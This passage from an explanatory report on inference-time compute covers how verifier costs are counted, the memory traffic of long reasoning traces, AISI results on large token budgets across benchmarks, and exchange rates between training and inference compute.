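Wu and colleagues also concluded that the 7B model was usually a better choice than its 34B relative. That conclusion is much weaker if one counts the compute used by the 34B reward model that scored solutions in all the experiments. The FLOP totals are the same with and without it. By the 2-FLOP rule, a 34B model uses nearly five times as much compute to read a solution as a 7B model uses to write it. Counting one reading per solution raises the 7B model's 32-sample REBASE run from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to about 8.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is enough compute for about 20 REBASE samples from the 34B model, including their scoring.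 The 34B model's accuracy was 42.9% with eight samples and 49.2% with 32, so with around 20 it may well have matched the 7B model.

REBASE's advantage over weighted voting should largely remain after this correction, because both methods use the reward model. That reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons with plain majority voting, which doesn't need a reward model.

### Charging for the verifier

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put the verifier's compute into the comparison. They studied generative verifiers, which write out a critique of a solution before giving a verdict. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of critiques per solution and λ the length of a critique relative to a solution, then the total cost in units of one solution is

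cost = S(1 + λV)

With 32 critiques per solution, the verifier matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. But each critique was twice as long as a solution, so generating and checking one solution took as much compute as generating 65. Even when Singhi and colleagues tried fewer critiques, the verifier needed eight times as much compute as voting to match it. The results for other models and tests were similar.

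| Model and test | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, with 128 times the compute |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, with 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, with 64 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double, with 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, with 16 times |

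In the first experiment, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and beyond that only verification could improve accuracy with more compute. Verification helped most on hard problems. Singhi and colleagues also found that the best number of solutions rose as the compute budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split is therefore about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

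A verifier that outputs only a score uses far less compute than one that writes a critique. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* compared the two kinds on AIME 2025, using 32 candidates from a 32B reasoning model. Generating the candidates took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Critiquing each one once took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, over 50% more than generating them. Scoring them with a 1.5B model took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 2% of the compute used for generation, partly because that model read only the final write-ups and not the reasoning before them.

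A single attempt was right 51.9% of the time, and a vote over 32 attempts was right 66.6% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt did worse than voting, at 60.8%. Combining the two methods gave the best result, 69.1%. The system averaged the scores within each group of matching answers and penalised small groups. The improvement over voting justifies the 2% of extra compute. The generative verifier outperformed this hybrid only above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, even at its most efficient setting of two critiques per attempt.

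The verifier's size relative to the generator also matters in guided search. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a search that generates fewer tokens by consulting a verifier along the way. With a 19-million-parameter probe as the verifier, the search used less estimated compute than high-budget alternatives. The study also paired a 3B generator with a 7B verifier, which takes more than twice as much compute to process a token as the generator takes to generate one.

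The choice of which tokens to count can change the result. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), checking the steps of a proof took an average of 44,761 output tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for one solution from Qwen3-14B. If only output tokens count, the fair comparison is with eight solutions. But the verifier also read 71,628 tokens, and if those count equally, the fair comparison is with 19. The verifier's accepted answers were right 88% of the time, compared with 83% for answers on which all eight solutions agreed. Only 35 problems had such an agreed answer, so the five-point difference could easily be chance.

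For agents, a candidate is a long record of actions, and reading ten of them can be expensive. *VeriHarness* (2026) compared the costs of several ways to choose among finished attempts by recent commercial models. Its own method, in which the verifier works as an agent, cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. With Flash, it cost a tenth as much as one rival method and improved accuracy over a single attempt by twice as much. With Opus, majority voting and best-of-N cost about twice as much as the new method, because both put all ten attempts into the prompt. Voting costs almost nothing when the answers are numbers, but here a model has to read the attempts to compare them.

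### Search on reasoning models

Models that already reason at length may do some of this searching inside a single answer, which could leave less for an external search to add. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on AIME and the hardest GPQA questions, generating over 30 billion tokens. No method was best for every model, and wider beam search never helped. Accuracy dropped sharply with more than two beams for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and stayed flat or fell for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

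However, this beam search had no verifier. It kept the continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability, which can still be wrong. The result is evidence against using compute for that kind of search, but it is weak evidence about search with a good process reward model.

Search with a learned scorer has a related weakness. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, an effect that *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies in beam search. Best-of-N selects by score once, while beam search does so at every step. In the widest setting of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a small Qwen3 model proposed 48 continuations per step and a reward model kept four. At that width, with the larger of two reward models, a new training method for the reward model added 4.9% over the strongest older method on both mathematics tests. A reward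 model trained on automatically guessed step labels did much worse. Every method scored the same number of candidates, so the differences came from the quality of the scores.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends using MCTS only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate. Such models are hard to build. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), labelling individual steps is expensive, and automatic substitutes have so far worked only in narrow domains such as mathematics.

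Newer designs are meant to waste less compute on bad reasoning. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) runs a fixed number of reasoning traces in parallel and replaces the weak ones with branches from the strong ones. Earlier pruning methods only stopped the weak traces, which saved compute but left part of the hardware idle.

### Small models and checkable tasks

In the best of these experiments, the same model attempts the same problems and only the method and budget change, so a gain can be attributed to inference compute. That is much harder when comparing different companies' products. But most of the experiments used models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and problems with short, known answers. Snell and colleagues chose MATH partly because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge and has to work out what follows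 from it. Their results may not carry over to tasks where the model lacks that knowledge.

On some other tasks, extra samples have made results worse. *VERDICT* (2026) tested five existing methods on six benchmarks that combine images and text, giving each method three times the compute of a single answer. Four of them lowered accuracy, including majority voting (by 1.7 percentage points) and self-refinement (by 5.9 points). The fifth raised it by 0.8 points. The paper's own method, which checks individual steps, raised accuracy by about 3.8 points but took 3.8 times as long as a single answer.

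Scientific equation discovery is closer to research, because the model doesn't have to reproduce a known answer and can keep improving on its best one. Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, had open models propose programs to fit biological and materials data, with budgets of up to 128 proposals. For a fixed budget, making several proposals per round over several rounds of refinement worked better than making all the proposals at once or refining a single one many times. The best number of proposals per round generally rose with the budget. The choice of search algorithm otherwise made little difference. The task still had an automatic checker, which measured how well each equation fitted the data, and the budget counted only the proposals, not the checks.

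Another problem is that a strong verifier may be solving the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, therefore recommends giving the verifier the same question without the candidates. If it does as well that way, the user could skip the sampling and ask the verifier directly. The study gives no compute ratios, because its strong verifiers were commercial models running on hardware the researchers could not observe. Controlled experiments on leading models are limited in general, because a FLOP count requires the number of active parameters, which developers often keep secret. Researchers who test those models usually have to compare prices instead.

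## Longer reasoning traces and larger token budgets

In a long reasoning trace, unlike in repeated sampling, each step can use the results of earlier ones. A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much dependent computation a model can do before it has to output a token. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from there. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 40 layers, so a 10,000-token trace can chain together up to 400,000 layers of computation, while a hundred separate 100-token answers can chain only 4,000 each.

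The trace also lets the model check its work and correct earlier steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It then gets all 20 right in 36% of attempts. If it rereads every step and fixes 80% of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1% and the success rate rises to 82%. Even if checking doubles the length of the trace, one checked attempt is better than two unchecked attempts, which have a 59% chance of including a right one.

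The benefit of extra compute depends on how well the model recognises its own errors. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its answers, but it often changed correct answers to incorrect ones. According to *More compute, more capability*, a summary of recent work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), extra compute seems to help most where agents can test their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics.

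### Attention and memory traffic

To write each token, a model with ordinary attention has to relate it to all the earlier ones. The software saves numbers called keys and values for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one. Doubling the length of a trace doubles both the number of tokens and the average size of the cache read for each one, so the total amount of cache reading quadruples.

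Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, put computation and memory traffic into one formula. For a single trace of L tokens after a short prompt, it reduces to

cost ≈ 2PL + (r + I)DL²

The first term is the 2-FLOP rule, where P is the number of active parameters. In the second term, D is the size of the cache per token, r depends on how the attention layers share the cache, and I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one unit of data. The formula doesn't count reading the parameters, because a busy server reads them once for a large batch of requests. Each request has its own cache, which the server has to read separately.

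The key-value cache of Qwen3-32B takes up 8 gigabytes at 32,000 tokens and averages half that over the whole trace. The chip reads the cache once for each token it generates, so generating the trace means reading about 128 terabytes. A 64,000-token trace would require reading about 512 terabytes.

Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that beyond 4,096 tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as the computation with the parameters. Their estimate is for models with full attention and includes memory reads, converted into FLOP at the rate of one Nvidia chip, the B200. The first section's figure for a 10,000-token answer, roughly 15%, is much lower because it counts only arithmetic.

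This accounting makes small models less attractive. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model. On the 2024 AIME exam, traces of more than 10,000 tokens were worthwhile only with the 14B and 32B Qwen3 models. With repeated sampling, a 14B model making fewer attempts was also more efficient than a smaller model making more. Some experiments in the previous section favoured small models at equal FLOP, but that advantage could shrink or disappear once memory traffic is counted.

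A long cache also takes up space that other requests could use. In an example from *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a 1.5B model's million-token trace fills the memory of an H100, a widely used data-centre chip. On a fully loaded chip, a trace S times as long therefore needs about S² times as much chip time. With the paper's method, the model reasons in chunks and keeps only the current chunk's cache, which makes chip time proportional to trace length. The method in *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) instead keeps a changing selection of earlier thoughts.

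Newer architectures reduce the compute and memory that long contexts require. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the quadratic growth of compute in ordinary attention as a basic constraint on inference scaling. At a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27% as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much cache. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises the compute per token by only a quarter, so the compute for a trace is nearly proportional to its length, although this count gives less weight to low-precision arithmetic. The model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. Qwen3-32B takes about 250,000 bytes per token.

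Commercial developers seldom publish such details, but response times give some indication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, measured how long models took to start answering as prompts got longer. According to its fitted curves, adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt delays the start of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer by 0.14 seconds, while adding them to a million-token prompt delays it by 0.32 seconds. For Claude Sonnet 5, the delay is 0.13 seconds in both cases. For GPT-6 Astra, the added delay also grows as prompts get longer. The test measured only how fast the models read input, so it is weak evidence of how fast they write long traces.

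The cost of running an agent can grow quadratically with the number of turns, even when the price per token is flat, because each new call rereads the conversation so far. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 5 prices per million tokens of $0.50 for rereading stored input, $6.25 for storing new input and $25 for output. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context per turn, half of them its own output. Fifty turns then cost about $3 and 450 turns about $118, which is 38 times as much for nine times as many turns. Rereading accounts for $101 of the $118.

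### Longer traces or more reinforcement learning

Slides from a Stanford (2026) course on reinforcement learning (RL) show that accuracy and response length rose together while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, as one would expect if using long traces well is partly a trained skill. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) examines how much of the gain comes from length by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from 3.6. At equal length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from traces about 30 times as long, which RL had trained it to use productively. By Ord's rough estimate, RL added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, but getting the full benefit made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

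Ord then compares two graphs from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, which plot the model's AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute, both on logarithmic axes. As Ord reads them, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the RL compute.

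The figure of 10,000 is approximate even on Ord's numbers. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times the compute. In a later OpenAI graph, o1 and then o3 went from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. That rate implies about 7,400 times, so both estimates are still far above 100.

Ord also finds that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. That matches the half-as-steep slope, since o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and the square root of ten is about 3.2. o3 in turn needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, but this is weaker support because Ord doesn't know how much RL compute GPT-5 had.

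Increasing RL added little to total training compute while developers did little of it. In Ord's illustration, raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds about 9% to the total, whereas getting the same improvement from longer traces would triple the compute needed for every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. From about that point, Ord expects most further gains from reasoning models to require more tokens per answer.

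Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. Harder tasks often need more steps, and RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass. But Epoch would take the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt" because OpenAI had removed the numbers from its chart's axes, the slopes are based on a few points, and scaling trends can depend on details that outsiders don't know. A later version of Ord's paper answers the first complaint with a labelled copy of the chart, which confirms that both axes span a factor of 100.

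Improvements in training weaken Ord's estimate more. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a common older method, though at a much smaller scale than o1. If the slope for RL doubled and the slope for inference stayed the same, the 10,000 figure would fall to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it made up little of the training bill. Ord's estimate is therefore reasonable evidence about OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models, but it may not describe current training. Epoch AI adds that the price of a given capability falls quickly, so a high inference cost may not last.

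### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The o1 chart covers one model on one exam. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published a much broader test, with 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The main experiment ran three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models on five benchmarks. The study also used earlier AISI cybersecurity results for ten models on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden string, and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

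The token budgets were between 5 million and 100 million per attempt, counting tokens read as well as written. Much of the usage was rereading. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier turns with a summary the model had written. This technique, called context compaction, lets an agent keep working after it would otherwise have run out of context.

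Models in the main experiment could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, they received only confirmation that the system had saved their answer. In the other, they received feedback on whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. To prevent loops, another model stopped an attempt after three or more equivalent submissions. Each model made five attempts per task in each condition.

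The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual range. The last column, calculated from the others, adjusts this gain for how much the budget rose.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
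| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small because its budget rose by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is not far below FrontierMath's. In its summary, AISI instead uses 1 million tokens as the baseline and reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks at 10 million. On HealthBench, over 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The figures for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are averages across models that differed widely, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

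McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score as flat if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By that standard, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the CTFs. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the ability to go further, and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On FrontierMath, scores flattened early for the two oldest models and generally kept rising for the later ones. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, scores for five of six models flattened between the usual budget and the tested one. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench every model's score had flattened by 16,000 tokens.

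A curve can be flat even though the model didn't use its whole budget. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model was repeating itself. On TerminalBench, 66% ended that way and the rest ran out of tokens. A better prompt or a more elaborate program around the model might have produced better results with the same budget, so McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

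Agents also stop early in other tests. In the blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI agents, give the example of PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to improve a small model. Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 coding models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

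### What newer models do with the extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues separated the progress between model generations into three parts, including reach and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. They estimate by regression that reach rose between the oldest and newest models by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the CTFs and 25 on TerminalBench, but by under 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks, and it improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

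Efficiency improved less consistently. On tasks they could solve, the newest models used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the CTFs, half as many on HealthBench and two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. They did not clearly use fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So newer models mainly improved by doing harder tasks, often with a large token budget. A test with a small budget can miss much of that improvement.

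AISI's estimates of time horizons show the size of the effect most clearly. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend in horizons for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

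AISI attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens, even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 CTFs, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. By that rule, an hour-long task needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, suggest a steeper increase, so the rule is mainly useful as a rough guide. In either case, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

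### Resubmitting, or starting again

Letting a model resubmit within one attempt raised success on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 if it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Someone with a new exam-style question usually has no such feedback to give, so the 9-point gain is more relevant in practice.

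The number of submissions needed to reach 90% of the gain also varied by benchmark. It was three on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the submissions were mostly short guesses. On TerminalBench, it was five with feedback and up to 14 without.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten separate attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens. Either approach counted as a success if any of its submissions was right.

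| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget above which ten did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

At smaller budgets, short attempts on the last three benchmarks ran out of tokens before making progress. The large gains on the first two are in coverage, so a user would still have to pick the right answer from the ten attempts. A small pilot suggested that a language model could do much of this picking on some benchmarks. Newer models generally gained less from starting again. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

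METR's results on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, suggest the opposite, though they come from older models. The score from a single attempt typically levelled off over time, but taking the best of more and more attempts kept raising it, which surprised METR's researchers. Picking the best attempt was easy because agents can usually see their score as they work on these tasks.

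### When longer reasoning hurts

More reasoning can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that each round of rethinking fixes 20% of wrong answers and turns 10% of right ones wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55% after one round, but a model that starts at 80% falls to 76%. With more rounds, both approach about 67%. Rethinking can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

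AISI's main scores give credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. They didn't fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct solutions. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore benefit less from larger budgets than the main scores suggest.

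McFadyen and colleagues also cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, including simple counting questions with distracting details. These tasks show that the effect exists, but they can't show how common it is in ordinary use, because the researchers designed them to produce it.

### Reporting performance against spending

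If scores depend this much on the budget, ranking models by a single score can be misleading. Suppose model A scores 40% at $1 per task and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in spending, while model B scores 30% at $1 and gains 15. A is ahead at $1, they are level at $10, and B leads by 10 points at $100.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown proposed that evaluators report performance as a curve against compute. Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, argued that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. Under his proposal, preparedness frameworks, the policies in which developers set out what safeguards a dangerous capability requires, would also have to account for how much compute people could realistically use.

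The main difficulty is that the most expensive runs are often the most informative. AISI is working on ways to predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs, but it is not yet known whether this is possible. The two-part power laws in the second section are one reason for caution, since forecasts from small trials can be too optimistic.

People who compare many models will still want a summary number. METR (2026) compares possible metrics in a July note, treating an agent and a human each as a curve of score against spending.

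| Metric | What it measures | If scores keep rising with spending |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | Performance at one chosen budget | Depends on the budget chosen |
| Score at the plateau | Performance once more spending stops helping | Undefined without a plateau |
| Spending at a fixed score | Cost of reaching a target | Works if the agent can reach the target |
| Return to spending | How steeply the score rises | Works if the curve has a regular shape |
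| Cost-adjusted score | Value of the result minus its cost, at the best budget | Works, but someone has to put a value on the score |
| Time horizon | Human time needed to match the agent | Depends on the agent's budget |
| Expenditure horizon | Highest budget at which the agent matches or beats a human | Works until the agent wins at every budget |
| Relative cost at a fixed score | Human cost divided by agent cost | Works even then |

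METR doesn't recommend one metric for every purpose. The cost of reaching a fixed score is simple to track from year to year, but it leaves out hard tasks that older models can't do at any price. The expenditure horizon uses both curves in full, but it becomes unstable if they rise at similar rates, because a small measurement error then moves the crossing point a long way.

The value of a higher success rate may also not be proportional to the gain in percentage points. Going from 90% to 99% reliability cuts failures to a tenth, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. METR suggests that a logarithmic measure of reliability may be more suitable in such cases, which would make spending at the top of the curve look more worthwhile.

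METR also recommends telling agents their budget in advance, since a person with a week to work would plan differently from one with a day. Ideally, the spending figure should include every cost of the work, which for an agent trying to optimise something by experiment means the cost of the experiments as well as the tokens.

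## Exchange rates between training and inference compute

A developer can reach a given score by training a model heavily and letting it answer briefly, or by training it less and letting it give longer or repeated answers. On a graph of training compute against inference compute per answer, with both axes logarithmic, the combinations that give the same score form a curve whose slope is the exchange rate. At a rate of 1.4, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 25 times as much.

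Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only along part of the curve. A model with too little training has almost no chance on the harder problems, so no practical number of attempts will bring it to the required score. At the other end, every answer takes some minimum compute, which further training can't reduce. The curve therefore runs almost parallel to an axis at each end and looks like a rounded L. The span of a technique is how far training and inference compute can change before the technique stops working.

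### From Hex to language models

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search compute in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, which learns through self-play and chooses moves by tree search, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the largest board, 9 by 9, Jones let snapshots search between 1 and 512 positions per move. At equal playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in search compute, an exchange rate of about 1.2 in orders of magnitude. The trade-off ended when the search was down to one position per move and could not be reduced further.

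The result surprised Jones, who had thought of inference compute as much cheaper than training compute. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position. This helps explain why a search that uses far less compute than the training run can replace much of that training, but only for one move at a time.

Two years later, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated spans for several techniques, mostly for language models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

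| Technique | Span in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Span in inference compute | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 |

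When answers can be checked with little effort, which requires something like a proof checker, a millionfold increase in inference compute can make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute. For tree search, the range over which one can be traded for the other shrinks suddenly towards zero as a model approaches perfect performance. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of the other. Saving that much training compute usually takes between one and two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Epoch AI adds that developers can often combine techniques to extend the range. The estimates are older than reasoning models, and the table has no figures for chain of thought, the written-out reasoning that those models later made much longer.

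### Gains expressed as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training compute would match the improvement a technique makes to a finished model. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. If the technique raises a model trained with compute C to a score that would otherwise take compute C′, the gain is C′/C. Their estimates came from published results, not new experiments, and were often only lower bounds.

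Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The extra fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The compute needed for inference varied much more, and techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute for either fine-tuning or inference.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (a calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on some benchmarks | 1 |
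| Chain of thought | about 9 on some benchmarks | up to 10 |
| LATS, a tree-search agent, on programming | over 10 | 80 |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers, on mathematics | over 26 | 200 |
| AlphaCode with 1,000 times as many samples | over 100 | 1,000 |

The last column compares each model with itself. An exchange rate instead requires comparing the enhanced model with the larger one it matches, which uses more compute per token. In tests of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, a version with 284 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 8.7 billion parameters and a thousand samples. Each of the small model's samples took about a thirty-first of the compute, so its total inference compute was only 33 times as high, while its training had taken about a hundredth as much. That is an exchange rate of at most 0.75. By the same reasoning, the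 verifier multiplies its own model's inference compute by 200 but uses only about eight times as much as one answer from the larger model. These are single pairs of models, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the curve, but they show that a large part of the added inference compute can be avoided if the training saving comes from using a smaller model.

A high gain can also mean that more training does little for that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple trend to the results of Minerva, a mathematics model that combined extra fine-tuning with majority voting, and got a gain of 1.2 million on one test, which they considered implausible. The measure also fails if no unaided model can do the task, as with tasks that require an agent to run code or browse the web. The team's chain-of-thought estimate came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little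 training for its size. This made extra training look less useful than it was, and newer models gave much smaller gains.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to OpenAI's o1, estimating how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match it. The early reasoning models had a gain of roughly 10 on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME. If their traces were about 30 times as long as ordinary answers, as Ord found for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange rate was about 1.5. This is only a rough estimate because it combines figures from two companies' models and leaves out the reinforcement learning.

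### Overtraining for cheap inference

Developers also move along the curve in the other direction, spending more on training to make each answer cheaper. They usually measure this against the Chinchilla scaling law, which says how to get the lowest prediction error, or loss, from a fixed amount of training compute. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the law has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

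where E is a floor that no model can get below and the other letters are fitted constants. In practice it leads to about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with a higher ratio is "overtrained", meaning that a larger model with less data would have given a lower loss for the same training compute. The 70-billion-parameter example from the first section has 214 tokens per parameter, over ten times the Chinchilla ratio.

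The smaller, overtrained model can still use less compute overall. Sardana and colleagues calculated how to minimise total training and inference compute for a given loss. A developer who expects 2 trillion tokens of use could replace a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data. By the 2-FLOP rule, this saves about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP in use and adds about 0.7 × 10²² in training, which cuts the total by 17%. For a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of use, the best replacement has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, and saves 28%. The change is small when use is light. The best replacement for a 7-billion-parameter model that will process only 100 billion tokens has 6 billion parameters.

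In the formula, the term A/N^α doesn't depend on data, so a model below a certain size can never reach the target loss. Researchers disagree about where that limit is. An earlier estimate put it at about 30% of the Chinchilla size. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter and found no point at which more data stopped helping. But the gains came more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict, so very small replacements probably save less than calculated.

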